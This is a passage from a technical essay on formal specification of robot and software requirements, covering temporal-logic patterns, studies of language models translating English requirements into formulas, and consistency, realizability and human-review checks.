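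The best-known figures for the time this work takes come from studies of NASA's plans for automated air traffic control. *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol* (Zhao and Rozier, 2012) examines a design in which a human controller handles aircraft conflicts that are still several minutes away. A ground computer called TSAFE can take over as a conflict gets closer, and does so automatically when less than a minute remains. Rozier later reported that people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs for this study, while the model checker ran for less than 10. A follow-up study of many alternative designs took over 1,000 person-hours to prepare. Its 1,620 checks averaged about five minutes each, for a total of about 135 hours of computing.

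The first of these figures is probably too low. Zhao and Rozier originally reported about 100 person-hours for interviews with the system's architects alone, and another three person-months, or roughly 500 hours, for building the models. Computing took about 9 hours. Both figures include the system model M as well as the requirements, so they overstate the effort of writing φ. The follow-up is more encouraging than it looks, because 1,000 hours over 1,620 checks is around 40 minutes per check. Most of the work was reusable. However, the human total rose to over 2,000 hours when validation and an analysis of possible faults were included.

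One requirement from the first study gives an idea of where the hours go. The designers wanted an aircraft to stop following the human controller's commands once the controller had handed it over to TSAFE. The first formula said that an aircraft never carries out a controller's command while the controller is not in charge:

G ¬(¬controller_in_charge ∧ controller_command_executed)

The model checker found a violation in which the aircraft carried out an old command just after the handover. But the design allowed this, because TSAFE's instruction would follow and override the old one. Zhao and Rozier therefore rewrote the formula so that such harmless cases no longer violated it.

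The new version exposed a flaw. Suppose TSAFE detects an urgent conflict between aircraft 1 and 3 and selects a turn for aircraft 3 only. Just before TSAFE takes over, the controller sends aircraft 1 a command. TSAFE sends aircraft 1 nothing, so its pilot obeys the controller and may fly back into the conflict. The designers therefore had TSAFE tell aircraft 1 to hold its current route. They made this change, and another from the same study, before anyone had built the system. A few hundred hours is a modest amount of work for that result, though most robot projects have much smaller budgets than national air traffic control.

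### Patterns, guided authoring and mining

Engineers can save some of this effort by reusing formulas. In 1998 Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published a catalogue of specification patterns, which are tested solutions to recurring problems. Each entry has a name, a purpose, a formula and a scope, the stretch of time in which it applies. Suppose the delivery robot must answer every call for help before its shift ends. A correct formula is

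F end → ((call → (¬end U (answer ∧ ¬end))) U end)

and few people would get that right at the first attempt. With a catalogue, they only have to recognise the requirement as "response, before an event" and fill in the names. Rozier notes two drawbacks. The catalogue's formulas are hard to combine, and some of them don't quite match their informal descriptions. Later researchers replaced the formulas with automata, diagrams of states and transitions, which combine better but are harder to check for mistakes.

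In the collection of requirements that FRET's developers assembled, five patterns, each a combination of fields, account for 70% of the requirements they could express. But the collection comes mostly from research papers, and the same five patterns cover only 3 of the 21 requirements from the self-flying aircraft. Industrial requirements depend much more on operating modes such as take-off and landing. A short catalogue of patterns is therefore a good place to start, but a team designing a real vehicle will soon need patterns it doesn't include.

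Guided authoring puts such knowledge into a program that leads the writer through the choices. Rozier observed in 2016 that earlier tools of this kind had not been widely adopted. Several now exist, including PSPWizard, which builds formulas from a menu of patterns. FRET lets people type the sentence, then explains and simulates the resulting formula. Language models can now draft the formula from ordinary English. RTX, the company behind the self-flying aircraft, said that FRET made the work accessible to engineers with little training in formal methods, but that understanding conditions and modes took more than a novice's intuition. One example is the difference between "upon" and "whenever".

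Specification mining requires little or no writing because a program extracts the rules from existing software. One method traces every path through the source code, but it often can't distinguish normal use from error handling. Another method records values while the software runs and tests them against a library of standard rules, such as "x is never negative". The resulting rules depend heavily on which runs were observed, and some concern unimportant internal details.

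A mining program given a year of the delivery robot's logs might report that the robot never came within 0.6 m of a person and that it always passed the reception desk on the left. Both rules fit every recording. A person knows that the first matters and the second is an accident of where the depot is, but nothing in the logs distinguishes them, because logs record what the robot did, not what it should have done. More data would remove some accidental rules, but it would also confirm any mistake the robot makes consistently. Mining the software of Uber's test car could have produced the rule that the car holds off braking for one second after recognising an emergency. A check against that rule would have reported any version that braked sooner as faulty.

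A new system has no code yet, so Rozier suggests mining rules from the previous version's code, which helps when the two systems are similar. Engineers then have to decide which mined rules still apply and which were never intended, and having them listed makes this easier. To find what the new system must do that the old one could not, they still have to ask what could go wrong at each step.

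## Using language models to write specifications

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can turn a team's English descriptions of its safeguards into formulas within seconds. Pattern catalogues and FRET require engineers to learn patterns or keywords first, whereas a language model accepts any wording. However, the resulting formula can be valid logic and still mean something different from the original sentence.

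### From sentence to formula

Suppose an engineer types "Every call for help must be followed by an answer." The model first has to choose the basic propositions, the statements that are true or false at each step. Here they might be "call" and "answer". It then has to choose the operators that connect them, and English often leaves that choice open. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give three readings of a sentence of this form. For the delivery robot they would be:

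- G(call → answer): the answer comes in the same step as the call.
- G(call → X answer): the answer comes one step later.
- G(call → X F answer): the answer comes at some later step.

Choosing propositions is harder when a project already has a fixed list of signal names. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), general-purpose models were given such a list with each requirement, and they failed mainly by inventing names or using ones that did not match. GPT-4o, an old model, wrote a formula with the right meaning only 8% of the time, or 15% after seeing five examples. The mistake would matter with any model, because a rule about "help_request" does not constrain a robot whose software calls that signal "call".

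The next step is to check the syntax. A program called a parser rejects any formula that breaks the rules of its grammar, such as one with a missing bracket, and the model uses the error message to try again. Some tools also prevent such errors while the model is writing, by blocking any symbol that could not continue a valid formula. LTLGUARD does both, and it also searches a library for similar requirements with known formulas and adds them to the prompt as examples. Andresel and colleagues designed it for small models that a company can run on its own computers, so that confidential requirements don't leave the company.

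The researchers tested the tool on 70 requirements with different parts switched off to measure what each part contributes. On its own, the language model Qwen2.5-14B wrote valid formulas 96% of the time and correct ones 69% of the time. When they put the grammar in the prompt and blocked invalid symbols, 97% of the formulas were valid but only 50% were correct, which suggests that correct syntax is little guide to correct meaning. Adding the retrieved examples raised the correct share to 76%, and the best combination of parts reached 79%.

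The examples also influence how the model interprets an ambiguous sentence. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" can refer to times when a and b are not both true, or to times when neither is. The model followed the interpretation of a nearly identical sentence when the library contained one, and used the other interpretation when it didn't. A team can therefore set its conventions once in the library, but a mistake there will spread to every similar requirement.

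### 450 formulas from ordinary requirements

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested models without any of this support. They took 15 requirements from seven public software documents and gave six models a prompt with two worked examples. Each model attempted each requirement five times in separate sessions, for a total of 450 formulas. They judged every formula by hand and accepted any that captured the requirement's meaning, even if it differed from their own formula.

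| Model | Correct on the first attempt | At least one correct in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

The right-hand column helps only someone who can tell which of the five formulas is correct. Differences between the formulas are not a reliable sign of error either. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model, but only 37% of the pairs of formulas it wrote for the same requirement had the same structure, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways.

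The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. There were also 29 badly formed propositions, 23 formulas that could hold when the requirement was violated, and 18 missing temporal operators, but only 2 syntax errors. Some models combined several behaviours in one proposition. Others created separate propositions for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful", where one proposition and its negation would do. A checker treats these as unrelated, so it would accept a run in which both are true at the same time.

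The researchers' difficulty ratings predicted the results poorly. All 30 attempts succeeded on one requirement the researchers had rated hard, about retrying a failed set-up until one of several things happens, probably because its wording maps directly onto "until". But only 8 of 30 attempts captured a much shorter requirement, which states that only the user who started a call may talk, while the others may only listen. Many of the rest covered the talker but not the listeners, or the reverse.

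The worst result was 5 correct formulas out of 30, for a requirement about overriding an automatic mode. It permits manual override except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini wrote a typical wrong answer, shown here with longer names:

G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override_permitted)

This looks like a word-for-word translation. But an implication holds whenever its first part is false. During EMCON, "¬emcon" makes the first part false, so the formula holds whether or not the system permits an override. While the automatic mode is on, there are four cases:

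| Condition | Override at the next step | Model's formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither active | Permitted | Holds | Met |
| Neither active | Refused | Fails | Violated |
| EMCON active | Refused | Holds | Met |
| EMCON active | Permitted | **Holds** | **Violated** |

The formula covers the permission and leaves out the prohibition, which is presumably why somebody wrote the requirement. A system that always permits an override would pass a check against it. The missing half is a second formula:

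G((auto ∧ (emcon ∨ hero)) → X ¬override_permitted)

The same mistake could easily happen with the delivery robot. If "the robot may use the lift except during a fire alarm" becomes G(¬alarm → lift_permitted), the formula does not forbid the robot from using the lift during an alarm.

The accuracy figures are rough because they come from only 15 requirements. The two about the call and the override account for about 40% of the wrong formulas, so a different set of requirements could have changed every model's score noticeably.

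### Newer models and larger tasks

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 68% of the time without examples and 69% with them, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% and 67%. These scores are lower than GPT 5.2's 83%, but the test was very different. The researchers generated random formulas, some with temporal operators nested nine deep, turned them into English by fixed rules and had three language models paraphrase the results. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew.

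Few engineers would write a requirement with nine nested temporal operators. The test also used placeholders such as "prop1", which kept the models from choosing bad propositions but also from drawing on knowledge of the world. Some of the paraphrases were faulty too. The researchers reviewed those that every model had failed on and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about 10 percentage points. The results therefore show only that long chains of logic still cause newer models trouble, not that newer models are worse.

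A robot project usually starts with a description several paragraphs long, and somebody has to extract the individual requirements from it. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of three robot scenarios. Gemini missed 28 of the 71 requirements the researchers had identified, including ones about battery charge and human fatigue in one scenario. It also added plausible rules that the descriptions did not contain, such as a safe following distance.

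Gemini did better at translation, for which the researchers supplied the requirements. Of 72 formal queries, 69 compiled and 56 counted as correct, although a language model made that judgment for 31 of the 56. The extraction errors are more worrying than the translation errors, because a reviewer can examine a wrong formula but may never notice a missing requirement.

Specifying an entire design is harder still. TLA+ is a language that Amazon and Microsoft use to check the designs of large distributed systems. A TLA+ specification describes both the steps a system can take and the properties it should have, so a language model has to write the system model M as well as φ. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with four styles of prompt. The share of specifications that parsed was 26.6%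 with the best style for syntax, and the share that passed model checking was 8.6% with the best style for that test.

Under the other three styles no specification passed, but 97% to 99% of those failures came from faults in the experiment's set-up, such as missing files, so these results don't measure the models' ability. The researchers also tested five commercial models with one of the affected styles. GPT-5 did best: all 26 of its specifications parsed, and 7 passed the model checker. If the same faults affected its runs, 7 is an underestimate. However, a specification can pass the model checker and still describe a different system from the one in the English text.

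### Pairing a model with a symbolic checker

A parser detects only errors of form, but other programs that follow fixed rules of logic can detect some errors of meaning. LTLGUARD, for example, checks whether any run could satisfy all the formulas together. It detected the conflict among three requirements that Andresel and colleagues gave it: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made.

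They then reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", and the model wrote G ¬request, which means that nobody ever makes a request. The checker again reported a conflict, because the mistranslation clashed with the third requirement. This was partly luck, since without the third requirement the faulty formula would have passed, because a system that receives no requests cannot fail to grant one. With two other rewordings, one version of the tool joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", which hides the conflict.

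*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker to compare drafts from several models. The tool converts each formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs the formula permits, then computes runs that one automaton accepts and another rejects. Suppose two models translate "the robot must stop when a person is near". One writes G(near → F stopped) and the other writes G(near → X stopped). A run in which a person appears and the robot keeps moving for two steps before stopping satisfies the first formula but violates the second. The tool checks such runs against the English text and sends the models feedback on which behaviour to add or remove. This cycle repeats until the drafts converge or the tool reaches a limit.

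The method scored 8 to 18 percentage points higher than the previous best on benchmarks without ambiguous sentences. Saha and colleagues first had to clean those benchmarks, including one where 76% of the test items also appeared in the training data. The sentences were also unrealistically easy. Four models' first drafts agreed in meaning 87% of the time on a benchmark averaging 9 words per requirement, but only 25% of the time on sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words. After refinement, 89 of the 106 sections that the researchers reviewed met a necessary condition for correctness, though a wrong formula could also meet it.

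Comparing drafts works only if the drafts differ. If every model makes the same mistake with the override, there is no disagreement to find.

Bayat and colleagues instead use fixed rules to translate the finished formula back into English, and ask the user to confirm it before their software builds a controller. This should expose a missing phrase or a wrong proposition, but probably not the override error. That formula would translate back to roughly "always, if the automatic mode is on and neither EMCON nor HERO is active, then override is permitted at the next step", and most people would take this to mean the same as the original.

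### Specifications written from code

When a program already exists, a model can read it along with the requirement. The specification then usually consists of preconditions, which must be true when a function starts, and postconditions, which must be true when it finishes. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for this task. The researchers took 110 small programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and removed everything except the code, the English comments and the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then had to restore the specifications and the proof hints the verifier needs.

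The two models together succeeded on 98% of the programs within eight attempts when they were given the verifier's error messages. Five fresh attempts without those messages solved only 57%. The preconditions and postconditions were logically equivalent to an expert's for 106 of the 110 programs, and in the other four the models had followed the code instead of the comment. For instance, according to one comment, the program should return any position at which a value occurs in a list. The code happened to return the first such position, so the model wrote a specification that required the first.

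That was harmless because the code was correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, examined what happens when it isn't. They gave three models the requirements for programming-contest problems, together with 903 faulty programs, without revealing that the programs were faulty. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject such a program. The researchers distinguish three kinds of unfaithful specification:

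- A **wrong** specification makes the verifier reject the program but does not match the requirement.
- A **weak** specification lets the program pass because it demands too little.
- A **misled** specification lets the program pass because it describes the bug as intended behaviour.

| Result for 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 235 | 222 | 219 |
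| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Could not be classified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |

Each model produced a faithful specification for about a quarter of the programs. Misled specifications were less common than wrong ones but more dangerous, because they lead the verifier to approve a faulty program. They have the same weakness as rules mined from code, even though the models were also given the requirement.

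GPT-5.5 probably wrote faithful specifications more than a quarter of the time. Its specifications were complicated, and the automatic classification often couldn't handle them, so some faithful ones may not have been counted. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 seems to have understood the requirements better than its specifications suggest. When it reasoned in English about whether 557 of the study's programs met their requirements, its average accuracy across correct and faulty programs was 91%.

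The study also included 500 correct programs, for which passing the verifier was a poor measure of a specification's quality. GPT-5.5's specifications passed for 37% of these programs when it was given only the code, but for 25% when it was also given the requirement. Specifications that follow the requirement can be harder to prove than those that mirror the code, so a team that keeps whatever passes will tend to favour specifications copied from the code, including its bugs. Repeated repair has a similar problem. Three rounds of feedback gave the two other models more faithful specifications for faulty programs, but GPT-5.5's total fell from 256 to 251.

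Unreliable specifications can still find bugs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Language models wrote postconditions from English descriptions, and these caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that Daikon, a well-known specification miner, had missed. The models were from the GPT-4 era, so current ones may well do better.

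### Whether the bottleneck has gone

In the Dafny results, the two language models produced what an expert would have written for nearly every program, and a call to them cost about 8 cents. This is the best evidence for the claim that language models have removed the bottleneck in writing specifications, but the programs came with clear comments, correct code and good tests, so somebody had already decided what each program should do. In the robot and aircraft projects, that decision took most of the time, and it required discussions that a faster way of writing formulas does not replace.

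Lahiri argues that the central bottleneck is now validating specifications, because only users know what they meant. The study of 450 formulas supports this view. At GPT 5.2's accuracy of 83%, a model translating the dressing robot's 117 requirements would get about 20 wrong, assuming they are about as hard as Newcomb and Ochoa's. At 95%, it would still get about six wrong. Nobody would know which ones, so someone would have to review all 117, and Siu and colleagues found that people without much training do that badly.

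How much this matters depends on what the specification is for. If a team is looking for bugs and would otherwise have no specification, catching one in eight is a clear gain, and a wrong formula does little more harm than a false alarm. If the team wants to prove that a robot is safe, a formula with a missing prohibition is worse than no formula, because the proof will succeed and people will rely on it. For assurance, the evidence favours the view that the work has moved from writing specifications to reviewing them.

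Better models will make fewer logical slips, and the override error may soon disappear. Somebody will still have to specify whether "timely" means 5 seconds or 30, but quick drafts can make that easier. In a small study that Lahiri describes, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often when a tool asked them to approve or reject test cases on which candidate programs differed. A tool could similarly ask people to judge runs that satisfy one draft formula but not another. Somebody who cannot read either formula can still decide whether a robot that rolls on for two steps before stopping has done what they asked.

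## Checking that a specification is consistent and says what was meant

A computer can find some faults in a specification without knowing what anyone wanted. If one rule keeps the delivery robot's lid locked at all times and another opens it at the address, something is wrong whatever the team intended. Rozier describes four automatic checks for such faults:

| Check | What the engineer supplies | What the tool looks for |
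|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Formulas | A run in which the formulas hold |
| Vacuity | Formulas and, usually, a system model | Parts of a formula that made no difference to the result |
| Coverage | Formulas and a system model | Parts of the model that no formula constrains |
| Realizability | Formulas, with the variables divided into the robot's and the environment's | A strategy that meets the formulas whatever the environment does |

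### Satisfiability, vacuity and coverage

An ordinary model checker can test whether a specification φ is satisfiable. The engineer gives it a universal model, which allows every possible sequence of values, and has it check ¬φ. If the checker finds a run that violates ¬φ, that run satisfies φ. If it finds none, φ is contradictory.

Rozier recommends running this check on φ, on ¬φ, and on all the requirements joined by "and". If φ is unsatisfiable, the model checker will report a violation whatever the design. If ¬φ is unsatisfiable, φ is true of every run and so forbids nothing. For example, someone who wants the robot to keep returning to its charger might write G(charging → F charging), which is always true because F ("eventually") includes the present moment. The joint check finds requirements that can each be met alone but not all together.

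In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but Rozier's group found ways to make the check much faster, and free tools exist. The check's main weakness is that a specification passes if even one possible run satisfies it. For example, a set of rules for a busy lobby passes if the rules hold on a day when nobody comes in.

Vacuity checking tests for a similar problem after a requirement has passed. The tool replaces part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and runs the model checker again. Suppose the robot's model satisfies G(near → F stopped) and still satisfies it when "false" replaces "F stopped". Then nobody ever comes near the robot in that model, and the pass is no evidence that the robot can stop. Checking the whole formula takes roughly one extra run for each part. Some vacuity checks need no model, but they miss many errors.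 A vacuous pass can be harmless. For example, a rule about fire alarms holds vacuously in a model of a day when no alarm sounds.

To measure coverage, a tool can change the model in one place, for instance by letting the parcel lid open in the lobby, and repeat the checks. If every requirement still holds, none of them constrains the lid there. Repeating the checks for every change is slow, but some tools measure coverage during a single model-checking run. Engineers have used coverage checks on the requirements for an aircraft control system. Researchers define coverage in several ways, but none of these measures can reveal that the requirements omit something if the model omits it too. For example, if the model contains no stairs, the requirements can reach full coverage without a rule about stairs.

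### A person beside a blocked fire exit

Realizability is a stricter test than satisfiability because the environment need not cooperate. The checker treats the problem as a game in which, at each step, the environment sets the variables it controls and the robot responds. If the robot has a winning strategy, the requirements are realizable, and the strategy is a design that meets them. If it has none, some tools return a smallest set of conflicting requirements, and one tool lets the engineer play the robot's side to see how the robot loses.

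Suppose the robot has two rules:

- If a person is near, be stopped: G(near → stopped).
- If blocking the fire exit, be moving: G(blocking → ¬stopped).

Both hold in a run where people approach the robot only in other places, so the pair is satisfiable. Now suppose that the robot controls only its wheels, while people can walk up to it and can also push it in front of the exit. The environment then controls both "near" and "blocking", which gives four cases:

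| Person near | Blocking the exit | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Stopped |
| No | Yes | Moving |
| Yes | Yes | Stopped and moving |

No robot can do what the last row requires, so the rules are not realizable. The dressing robot's rules about confirming commands conflicted in this way.

The answer depends on what the robot controls and what its environment controls. If nobody could push the robot, it could avoid the conflict by never going near the exit, and the checker would report that the rules are realizable. That might be a sensible design, but the robot might also never leave the depot unless another requirement obliges it to deliver parcels.

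The team can repair the rules in several ways, but each has a drawback. It can add the assumption G ¬(near ∧ blocking), so that the guarantee applies only if nobody comes near while the robot blocks the exit. The rules would then pass the check, but people head for the exit during a fire, so the assumption would fail when the guarantee is most needed.

Another repair is to give one rule priority. If keeping the exit clear takes priority, the stopping rule becomes G((near ∧ ¬blocking) → stopped), and the robot may drive off with somebody's foot in front of a wheel. If stopping for people takes priority, the exit rule becomes G((blocking ∧ ¬near) → ¬stopped), and the robot stays in the doorway for as long as anyone is near it.

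The team can also weaken the stopping rule to G(near → slow), where "slow" means below walking pace. A slowly moving robot then meets both rules, but the change also lets the robot creep around people everywhere else in the building. It would be better to allow slow movement only in the case that causes the conflict:

G((near ∧ ¬blocking) → stopped) ∧ G((near ∧ blocking) → (slow ∧ ¬stopped))

together with the original exit rule.

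### The cost of checking realizability

A person can check the realizability of two short rules with a table. For LTL in general the problem is 2ExpTime-complete, so the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially, and no algorithm can avoid this. A formula with n parts can require an automaton with about 2ⁿ states, because the states must record which parts still have to come true. Some of the automaton's transitions can depend on guesses about the future, for example that nobody will come near again. A robot has to act without knowing the future, so the checker must track every combination of guesses, and there can be about 2 to the power 2ⁿ of them. For n = 5 that is about 4 billion, and for n = 10 the number has more than 300 digits. Few practical formulas come close to the worst case, but the checker did time out on several groups of the dressing robot's requirements.

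Engineers can avoid much of this cost by writing in a restricted form. The best-known is Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1), which allows starting conditions, rules that relate one step to the next, and goals to reach again and again. Its goals fit the pattern

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

The formula means that if the environment keeps making each a true, the robot must keep making each g true. For example, if the lobby keeps clearing, the robot must keep delivering. The time to check such a specification grows only polynomially with the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states, which is manageable, but each further variable doubles the number. The fire-exit rules fit this form as they stand. The rule that every call must eventually get an answer fits once the engineer adds a variable that records an unanswered call.

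All the repaired fire-exit rules are realizable, so the realizability check can't help choose between them. It also doesn't detect a more basic mistake. The exit rule requires the robot to be moving, so a robot that rocks back and forth in the doorway satisfies the rule while still blocking the exit.

### How well people read formulas

A careful reader of the rule might notice the rocking robot. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people read and write LTL. They began after a roboticist introducing the logic in a talk made a mistake that the audience did not notice. Their participants were students on a logic course and researchers who already knew LTL.

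| Participants | Errors turning formulas into English | Errors turning English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, interviewed | 24% | 47% |

Many participants misread p U q as allowing q never to happen. They would think that locked U at_address only keeps the lid locked, when it also requires at_address to become true eventually. When participants wrote formulas, their most common error was leaving out the "always" operator, G. Without G, the rule near → F stopped applies only to the first moment of the run.

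Reviewing a specification is harder than translating one short formula, because the reviewer has to decide whether every run the rules allow is acceptable. Siu and colleagues set this task in their 2023 capture-the-flag experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Participants had to say whether a specification guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or could not be satisfied by any plan. Their accuracy averaged 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

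Participants erred more often by approving than by rejecting. Siu and colleagues suggest this was because people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The others were less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to help anyone decide which answers to double-check.

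The artificial setting may have affected the results. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer and lost nothing by approving a bad specification, whereas an engineer who does so may face an accident inquiry. They also didn't know from experience how often such specifications are right. On the other hand, the specifications had at most 49 symbols, and a real robot's rules would be longer. Siu told MIT News that formal methods might make systems interpretable in some abstract sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation".

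In a 2024 follow-up with 55 people, Siu and colleagues tried to improve how people check specifications by having them work through examples. Participants in two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a specification before approving it, or one losing path that obeyed it before rejecting it. One of these two groups also had a program that checked whether each path obeyed the rules.

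| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with a program checking the paths | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, though with 16 to 18 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% before, but this time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. Both groups of participants did 12 to 15 percentage points better than chance.

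The drawings help explain the errors. When a specification allowed a loss, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. They had understood the rules well enough to find good examples, but those examples could not reveal the losing paths that the rules also allowed. One participant had a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught and ask whether the rules would stop it. The follow-up suggests that software should do this search and show people the borderline cases, such as paths whose robustness is close to zero.

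Training may also help. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents software that drills learners on the misreadings found in the earlier research. But people who learn to read single formulas better would still have to think of cases like the rocking robot.

### Testing a specification with examples

Engineers can also test a specification the way they test a program. Lahiri proposes two measures, both based on a set of inputs with their correct outputs. A specification is sound if it accepts every correct output. It is complete to the extent that it rejects outputs altered to be wrong. A team can use both measures before writing any code.

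Lahiri's example is a function that returns the common elements of two lists. GPT-4's specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3].

| Result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
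| [2, 3] | Passes | Passes |
| [2, 3, 4] | Fails | Fails |
| [2, 2, 3] | Fails | Fails |
| [2] | Passes | Fails |
| [ ] | Passes | Fails |
| [3, 2] | Passes | Passes |

GPT-4's specification is sound on this test but far from complete. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, but doesn't require the result to include every element they share, so even an empty list passes. The correction replaces "if" with "if and only if". Across the whole collection of specifications, the automated measures found three that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

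The last row shows the limit of the method. Whether [3, 2] is wrong depends on whether order matters, which the request did not mention. The score also depends on which altered outputs the tester thinks to try. For the half-second stopping rule, G(near → F[0,0.5 s] stopped), a tester could take a recording in which the robot stops for a pedestrian and alter it so that the robot creeps forward for 0.4 s between halts. The altered recording would satisfy the rule and so reveal its gap, but the tester would have to think of creeping before trying this test.

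Tests with wrong outputs matter a great deal in practice. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) measured specifications that language models wrote for programming-contest problems. When the tests contained only valid examples, 77% of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed. The share fell to 58% after the researchers added invalid inputs and wrong outputs, many from contestants' attempts to break each other's programs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell only from 82% to 78%. (The paper swaps Lahiri's two terms and uses "soundness" for rejecting what is wrong.)

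*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) replaces the examples with a program verifier, which covers all inputs. A specification counts as complete if the verifier rejects each of a set of deliberately faulty versions of the program. But this method requires a correct program to start from, which a team designing a new robot does not have.

### Asking people about the cases that differ

Software can look for the cases that need a decision and ask people about those, instead of asking them to read a specification or invent tests. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment in which approving tests roughly doubled people's accuracy. Most of the 15 participants were PhD students, although Lahiri's account describes them as professional developers. Each participant did three small Python tasks, and in each task had to find the one correct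 program among five. The correct program came from a benchmark, and AI wrote the four faulty ones.

In one condition, participants saw all five programs and identified the right one 40% of the time. In another, the tool first showed them two tests, each with an input and an output, asked whether a correct program should pass, and removed the programs that conflicted with their answers. Accuracy rose to 84%, and participants reported less mental effort. Removing one or two wrong programs raises the chance of a lucky guess only from one in five to at most one in three, so luck explains little of the gain. However, each percentage comes from a single short task per person.

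In a third condition, participants had to supply the output themselves, and their accuracy was 64%, not significantly better than 40%. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 filled in approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. That mistake made the tool discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a test that showed 3, which seems likely given the bias towards approval in the capture-the-flag experiment.

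*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to temporal logic. Its program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the user's answers so far. It then computes a run that one of these formulas allows and another forbids. The program asks the user whether that run is acceptable, and either answer eliminates at least one formula.

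In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. At one point the program is choosing between "every pickup is followed later by a delivery" and a stricter formula that also forbids another pickup in between. It asks the user about a run with two pickups and then a delivery. The user rejects the run, which eliminates the looser formula. The program reaches the intended formula after 16 answers, without the user reading any formulas.

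The method always finds the intended formula or an equivalent if the formula is within the size limit and every answer is right. It did so for all 36 test formulas, using an average of 16 answers when any run was possible and 12 or 13 in simulated environments such as a small office. When Roy and Huang let the program stop early, it often returned a wrong formula. In the simulated environments, 60 random runs exposed the error in only 3 of 135 cases. A team that validates a robot's rules by watching randomly chosen recordings could easily miss similar mistakes.

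The method is not ready for a real delivery robot. The test formulas had at most seven symbols and no time limits such as "within half a second". Allowing nine symbols produced 31 million candidates in one trial. More importantly, a program simulated the user and never made a mistake. A single wrong answer from a person would permanently eliminate the intended formula. The method needs to be tested with people, and probably needs a way for them to answer "not sure" or change their minds.

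### Who can settle what was meant

In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) argues that a computer can check a program against a specification, but no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches what the user intended. For example, a request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2 or removing both, and further analysis of the wording will not settle which.

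A capable language model could often guess correctly what most people mean, which makes it useful for drafting and for a first review. But its judgment is weak evidence that a particular specification is correct. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own specifications and approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. A different reviewer might catch more of them, but those problems came with full written statements to check against, which robot projects often lack.

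Users can be wrong. In the missing-number task, half the people who had to supply an output gave one that contradicted the task's description. Putting important cases to several people separately would be sensible, since one person's mistake would then show up as a disagreement.

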